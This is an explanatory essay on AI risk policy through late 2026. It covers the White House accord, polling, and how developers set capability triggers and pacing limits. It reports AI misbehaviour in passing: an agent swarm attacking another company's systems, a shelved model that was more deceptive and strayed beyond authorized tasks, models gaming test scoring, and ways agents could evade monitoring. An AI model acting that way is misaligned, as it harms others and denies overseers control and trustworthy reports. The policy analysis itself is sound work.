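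Governments reacted within months. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an order that made companies training the largest models report to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Britain then held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test such models.

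If Biden's order counts as official recognition, it came five months after the extinction statement, nine years and three months after Bostrom's book, and more than 63 years after Wiener's article.

### Recognition lapses

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

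The United States had a new government, and a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had just made the race with China look closer. No disaster had happened since 2023, which also made the warnings easier to set aside. There was little new evidence that AI was safe. Official recognition of lead poisoning had lapsed in a similar way after 1926.

In September 2025 Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that Americans were increasingly wary of AI. She called the difference between their views and the optimism of people who work in the field "night and day".

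### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

The mood among AI company leaders changed in the summer of 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that Amodei gave the attack and AI's growing ability to build its own successors as his reasons. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that a slower pace would be worth the drawbacks.

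Trump replied on 14 September that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China would gain from limits on it. Basu (2026) points out in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change and his own impeachments.

Fifteen days later Trump met the same executives and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed too. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that it mentions future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while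 Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as more or less solved.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

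Trump's tone changed more than his position. He opposed regulation in both September and November, but in between he accepted that there was something to control, which he had denied on 14 September.

Politics probably played a part. Congressional elections were due in November, and 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An agreement that the companies were willing to sign was also an easy concession to make.

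### Which steps bind anyone

| Step | Official recognition? | Binding action? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes | Yes, but only a duty to report, and revoked after 15 months |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, in force August 2024 | Yes | Yes, in stages |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Yes, for the Trump administration | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October 2026 | Yes, more clearly | No |
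| Auditor deadline, 31 December 2026 | Already given | No |

The accord is the first clear sign that the Trump administration took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, though a sceptic could fairly choose the task force, because it gave a senior official responsibility for the subject. Neither is binding. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, so a company that breaks its promise to have an auditor on 1 January will not be breaking the law.

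The US federal government can compel an AI company when it wants to. ABC News mentions that the government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models. Anthropic had to obey, but the order set no rule for the rest of the industry. A few states have passed their own AI laws.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it was thinking mainly of particular uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Those duties took effect in August 2025, 21 months after the Bletchley summit, which was a shorter delay before action than with lead or ozone.

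The Act's duties for high-risk uses were supposed to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed most of them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until 2 August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*. The delay weakens the Act less than it might seem to, because the duties on general-purpose models bear most directly on the dangers Amodei described.

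### What Americans told pollsters

Several organizations polled Americans about AI in the second half of September 2026, between Amodei's essay and the accord or just after the accord, and asked quite different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers fears for human survival. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) gives results by party.

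| Pollster | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Speed of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| YouGov, 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |

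The widely quoted figure of 73 per cent concerned about human survival combines Quinnipiac's "very concerned" and "somewhat concerned" answers. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could still be "somewhat concerned" that AI could "potentially" cause it, so the 38 per cent who are very concerned are a better measure of alarm. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports another poll from that month, in which 63 per cent feared AI could end humanity.

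People can also think AI is developing too fast for reasons unrelated to extinction. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Support for some kind of control depends much less on wording. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, while just under half said the same about competing with China. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A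 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart on the gravest risk, that AI might end humanity. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026 the liberal figure had risen to 61 per cent, while the conservative figure was 44. But 54 per cent of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so Trump's dismissal of the danger had not reassured most of his party.

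### Whether insiders and the public see the same AI

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to American adults. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were surveyed in August. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but very different expectations of how it would develop.

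| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% (people with jobs) | 75% |
| Think AI could handle 80% or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% (those who use AI at work) | 59% |

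The two groups may agree on what AI can do in general, but the last line shows that the staff already save far more time with it, so the groups may not disagree only about the future. Many of the staff write software, which AI does especially well, and they know how to get the most from the models.

Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median result for American economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent using the public's answers and 17.1 per cent using the staff's. Beliefs about time savings explained more of the difference than anything else. Both groups drew much the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment, so they seem to reason in similar ways from different experience.

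Anthropic's staff are not typical experts, however, because they chose to work on AI and many stand to gain if it succeeds. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047.

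These dates do not directly contradict the 91 per cent, because making a single great discovery requires much less than beating nearly everyone at every desk job. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face attack and most of the year's mathematical results. Still, its answers show that experts disagree with one another about the future at least as much as they disagree with the public.

People can also expect rapid progress without fearing it. In surveys from 2024, the Pew Research Center found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's future effects, including on jobs, though both groups worried that the government would regulate it too loosely. By November 2026 some insiders had become more fearful. According to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, summarized by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed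 their most capable models could be safely released, and some were asking whether to train new ones at all. Outsiders had never used those models, so on this point they and the insiders did have different evidence about the present.

### Which evidence moved which people

AI products in daily use had the most influence in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the minds of researchers such as Hinton. Later, these products did less to frighten people. In *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call AI "simultaneously underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". Someone whose chatbot makes silly mistakes has some reason to doubt that it could take over the internet.

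Fear of job losses is older and steadier than the alarm of September 2026. When Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, 64 per cent named job loss, the most common worry, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking*. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Hugging Face attack came between the March and September polls and seems to have barely changed that result.

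Security incidents had much more influence on company leaders. Amodei cited the July attack, and more incidents followed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in tests and in the real world, most without known harm, and that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. The incidents probably affected the White House as well, at least indirectly, since Trump first attacked the companies' response to them and then turned it into an accord.

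OpenAI's own staff had given warnings too. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that the company's executives had brushed aside internal safety concerns months before its models began hacking outside systems. The attack prompted a serious response when those warnings had not, even though the executives learned little from it that their staff had not already told them.

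The mathematical results of autumn 2026 came too late to explain any of these polls. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation, on 6 October, and a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions on 26 October. By early December, 32 of the 100 most discussed problems in mathematics had been resolved within six months, most of them with help from AI.

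Mathematicians noticed the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said it introduced a completely new construction. This is strong evidence that AI can do original work, which many people had doubted. It is only indirect evidence of danger, because a system can prove theorems without having any tendency to escape control.

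Officials responded to AI's mathematical ability when it threatened something they were responsible for. The cryptographic weaknesses announced on 2 December led the NSA to urge faster upgrades and to consider limits on research, although most voters have never heard of the mathematics involved.

Lawsuits had the least to do with the fear of losing control. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after the polls and the accord. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions and given dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press. Such cases may well lead to rules for chatbots, but those rules would not necessarily address swarms of agents.

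### The case that the alarm is premature

Some critics think the alarm is manufactured. Sacks has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's warnings were a coordinated campaign tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the risks overblown, though he also has an interest because his company sells AI chips.

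Strict rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals, so the suspicion is not absurd. But Trump himself asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and greed does not easily explain such a call. The employees in the Axios report were voicing similar fears privately. Tobacco companies' private documents contradicted their public reassurances, whereas the AI industry's private and public statements largely agree. This suggests the fear is sincere, though it may be mistaken.

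The better arguments for waiting are about the evidence. AI agents have done little known damage outside tests so far, and companies often design those tests to provoke bad behaviour. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to take decades to outperform professionals in all areas. If the panel is right, governments have time to learn more, and rules written in 2026 might be designed for the wrong technology.

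The panel's dates deserve less weight now than they did in May, because AI has since done things in mathematics that few people expected so soon. An AI system could also break into computers before it outperforms every lawyer and accountant.

### The case that recognition came late

Official recognition in 2023 was early by historical standards. It came before any large harm, as it had with recombinant DNA but not in Myanmar. The American government is more open to criticism for then abandoning that recognition for 20 months, from January 2025 to September 2026, while the models improved quickly. As of December 2026, more than three years after Biden's order, the United States still has no general federal rule on the safety of the most capable models.

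Amodei's forecast of six to twelve months, counted from the date of his essay, covers 12 March to 12 September 2027. The White House's minimum standards are due 40 days before that period, which leaves companies very little time to meet them. Most of the EU's postponed duties start almost three months after it. If he is right, voluntary measures might arrive just in time, but the next binding ones will not. His forecast could easily be wrong by years, in which case the same timetable would look comfortable.

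Lock-in is also hard to date. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy. Each published model is locked in on the day of its release, so a safeguard against its misuse has to be ready before then.

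## How to set a trigger for AI capabilities

A capability trigger is a level of measured AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have the stated safeguards or limits in place. Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anyone who sets a trigger must choose a danger, a measurable sign of it, and a threshold that leaves enough time to respond. They must also choose the safeguard and decide who reads the measurement and what happens if the safeguard is not ready.

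### Choose the danger

Companies mostly track three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, but a company could use the requirement to ignore dangers it doesn't know how to test for. The other criteria can also be disputed. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, since OpenAI's earlier framework had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

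The Asilomar organizers left out biological weapons, which turned out to be a serious omission. A developer that leaves out a danger should therefore say so and name someone else who will watch it.

### Choose a sign that people can measure

| Sign | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a test | Cheap and quick | Stops being informative near 100% |
| Length of task a model can complete | Has no upper limit | Long tasks are expensive to build and time |
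| Trial in which novices work with and without the model | Close to the real danger | Slow, and may be too risky to run in full |
| Computing power used in training | Known before training starts | Misses improvements in method |
| Reports of incidents | Need no theory of how harm will happen | Arrive after something has gone wrong |

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. This definition describes the danger well but doesn't specify which test result would show that a model had reached the level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, makes a related complaint about the cyber level, which refers to automating attacks. A model might make human hackers far more effective long before it could replace them.

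Developers should watch several signs, because harm may first appear in one they did not expect. Atmospheric scientists, for example, were not looking for an ozone hole over Antarctica.

### Set the level early enough

A trigger set at the level where a model becomes dangerous comes too late, because the safeguard takes time to prepare. The faster the measured capability is growing, the lower the trigger should be set.

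Let *D* be the danger level and *d* the number of days in which the measure doubles. The safeguard takes *L* days to prepare and put into effect, which is its lead time, and tests come *m* days apart. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after a test. The developer finds out *m* days later and needs another *L* days to respond. During those *L* + *m* days the measure doubles (*L* + *m*)/*d* times. The safeguard is ready in time only if the trigger *T* is no higher than

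*T* = *D* × 2^(−(*L* + *m*)/*d*).

Like Mosca's inequality for encryption, the rule compares the time that preparation takes with the time left.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, provides a suitable measure. It times how long human experts need for various software tasks, and finds the length of task that a model completes in about half of its attempts. According to METR (2026), this length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* estimates a shorter current doubling time of 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158), based on models since 2023.

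Suppose a developer decides that a model needs a new safeguard before it can do 160-hour tasks, about a month of human work. The safeguard takes 180 days and tests come every 90 days, so *L* + *m* is 270. At 129 days per doubling, the measure grows by a factor of 4.27 in 270 days, so the trigger must be at 37.5 hours. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes a different doubling time but 129 days is correct.

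| Assumed doubling time | Trigger | Safeguard ready, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 104 days | 26.5 hours | 65 days early |
| 129 days | 37.5 hours | On time |
| 158 days | 49 hours | 50 days late |
| 213 days (seven months) | 66.5 hours | 106 days late |

The delay in each row is (*L* + *m*) × (1 − true *d* / assumed *d*). If the true doubling time is 20 per cent shorter than the developer assumed, the safeguard will be 54 days late, which is 20 per cent of 270 days. It is safer to assume a doubling time at the short end of the range, although the developer will then sometimes prepare a couple of months too soon.

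Shortening *L* and *m* helps more than estimating *d* better. If the developer could switch on a finished safeguard in ten days and tested every 30 days, *L* + *m* would be 40 days. Even with the old seven-month figure, the safeguard would then be only 16 days late.

People who study these trends closely still get them wrong. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that month-old forecasts of software ability already felt "much too conservative". Estimates of a single model's ability are uncertain too. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times METR's central estimate, partly because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. A developer allowing for an error that large would divide the trigger by 2.3 again, to get about 16 hours.

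Regular testing is also harder than the formula implies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements may come long after a release or not at all. Metavert puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, the best models passed the 37.5-hour trigger around September. But in October METR's list still lacked figures for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so a developer that relied on the list might not have noticed.

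The formula assumes steady growth. Better methods upset the early forecasts for RSA, and a new way of training could likewise take a model from below the trigger to above the danger level between two tests. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind partly dealt with this problem by aiming to test whenever effective computing power had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model.

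### Choose the safeguard

Possible safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers, better security against theft of the model, monitoring of AI agents, and limits on who can use the model. They are needed at different stages. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* prohibits releasing a model at the High level without sufficient safeguards. A model at the higher Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

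The swine flu campaign of 1976 shows why preparing a safeguard and using it should have separate triggers. A company can build and test a filter while a model's abilities are low, when a false alarm does little harm, and switch it on when they reach a higher level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 took a similar approach, in which the company would assess a model's abilities again while upgrading its safeguards.

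Someone also has to test the safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of OpenAI's measures against misuse but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A company that has not decided in advance how much assurance is enough will have to do so while a finished product waits for release.

### Decide who reads the measurement

Most AI companies interpret their own capability measurements. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The history of leaded petrol shows the risk of relying on companies' own assessments alone, since the industry ran and funded every study of the additive for forty years.

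By late 2026, outsiders were working inside the two leading American AI companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff roughly the same access as an employee. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

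Outside reviewers have already found problems. METR reported in October that two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring an important kind of training run. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

But these assessors cannot stop a release. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) rejects Anthropic's comparison of them to bank examiners, arguing that banks obey examiners only under threat of serious government penalties. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) later proposed a law that would make outside evaluators compulsory and let the government block both releases and internal training. If enacted, the law would answer much of Karpf's objection.

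### Decide what happens if the safeguard is not ready

When a trigger is met, a developer could hold back the release, offer the model only to vetted users, or stop training. The important choice is what happens by default while a decision is pending. When Bert Dunn's warning about reactor cooling stalled, the plants kept running under the old instructions. A trigger should instead hold the release until a named person has signed off on the safeguard.

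On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

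This limit was on bad behaviour rather than ability, but it is good evidence that a company will give up a planned release because of a test. The company probably lost little by doing so, because a replacement was ready within weeks.

### The first triggers, in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters against help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had passed the level that required these safeguards, but it had not established that it had.

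OpenAI did much the same. In June, as its models approached the High level for biology, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and bringing in outside experts. In July it treated its new ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical, so that a model triggers the alert before it reaches that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

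Like the biologists in 1974, all three companies acted before anyone could prove there was a danger. Prompting that early action was an important success for the triggers. It is harder to tell whether the levels were right, because nobody has shown how much these models would have helped a novice without the safeguards.

### Levels that move

Companies can also change a trigger as a model approaches it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

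On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy with Version 3.0, which separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company admitted its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and relies heavily on public risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

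GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, thinks on balance that it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to make commitments it will not keep. That is reasonable for a voluntary policy. But once a valuable model has reached a capability level, the company can always find a reason to call that level ambiguous, so the case for changing the policy is much more convincing if the company makes that case before seeing the model's results.

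### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also follow their framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

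SB 53 leaves each company to set its own thresholds. A company can raise them, but it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, so it would be hard to do this quietly.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Signatories define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that none of their models has reached. They estimate when their models will reach the next tier, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

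The code requires a forecast and a margin, which comes close to the lead-time rule, but it lets each company set the numbers. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit both the Californian and European rules.

### Tests that wear out and abilities that tests miss

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. A developer who had set a trigger at 50 per cent in March would have seemed to have plenty of time, but a model would have passed the trigger within eight months.

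GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup changed the model's score by almost 30 points, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of a model. A perfect score also does not show how much further a model's ability extends.

METR has had the same trouble with its own tests. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so it had to build longer ones as models improved. Tests can also overstate what models can do. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent illegitimate because the models had gamed the scoring.

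Developers can reduce these problems by preparing a harder test before the current one becomes too easy, and by letting testers use the tools and extra training that a determined user would. They can't eliminate the problems, which is another reason to set the trigger well below the danger level.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would remain useful for longer: perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely fragments. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

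Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had already linked loss to ability in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks if they had the same loss, and that some abilities appeared only once loss had fallen below a certain value.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on 22 November. Its models' loss on private computer code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which models began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but thought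 shared safety measures were more urgent. He suggested that companies agree not to pass certain limits until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. So the proposal names a danger and a sign to watch for, but leaves out most of the other decisions a trigger needs.

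Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists some of his examples, which compare OpenAI's loss figures with Anthropic's index of general capability.

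| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but differ by 15.5 points on the index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

Kaplan also objected that companies could shift the figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. And if loss were the only limit, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress. He would rather combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

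In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a perplexity limit could be gamed, using the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could catch up very quickly if the limit ended. They still support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. Each company now measures loss on its own code, but they think outsiders could easily build a shared test set to solve this problem.

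Kaplan is right that loss is not enough by itself, but an imperfect limit can still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that, at a fixed perplexity, models with published weights improved 52 per cent as fast as the best such models did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. If it also halved the growth rate of task length, the doubling time in the earlier example would rise to 258 days, and the trigger could be set at 77 hours instead of 37.5.

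### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic also announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on improving AI. Amodei wants a law that makes all companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

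The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. Most of the figures below come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
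| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks until AI automates AI research; 4 weeks until it automates nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI progress speeds up explosively |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's researchers keep working with the models they already have. The group thinks its estimate is slightly too low, and all these figures are very uncertain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports broadly similar results, but it uses the same group's model, so it is not independent support.

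The forecast is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the delay slows AI down much, but it does not measure the delay's main purpose, which is to allow more work on security before training starts. Nobody can steal a model that does not exist yet, so six more weeks of that work could matter even if the rest of the industry does not slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate, and it certainly gains little time.

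### The case against fixed triggers

Some critics think companies should slow down now instead of waiting for a trigger. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares planning to stop when a model becomes dangerous with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Westover criticizes a system in which a company must persuade auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, but most of the argument also applies to triggers.

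Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. A company could then carry on dangerously with their approval. Thieves could also steal its methods before any model reached the limit. Other countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now shows that a company or country is serious.

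Westover prefers rules that don't require judging each model, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old. Westover also acknowledges that the United States is only several months ahead of China, and that too long a pause could let an adversary build powerful AI first.

The lead-time rule answers part of the cliff argument because it is designed to start braking early. A developer that is unsure of the brakes can assume a larger *L*. The rule doesn't help with loss of control, because nobody knows where that cliff is. *D* is then a guess, and a precise formula can make it look more reliable than it is.

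Triggers are easier to defend for particular safeguards. A company can estimate how long a filter takes to build, and it may switch one on before it has proof of danger, as happened in 2025. Fixed capability levels are much less suitable for deciding how fast the whole field should move, because that also depends on security, rivals and how well people understand the models.

A general slowdown would also make triggers work better. It would lengthen *d*, so the same trigger would leave more time before capabilities reach the danger level. The two policies compete mainly for political attention, and a government that adopted only triggers might wrongly conclude that it had also dealt with the speed of progress.
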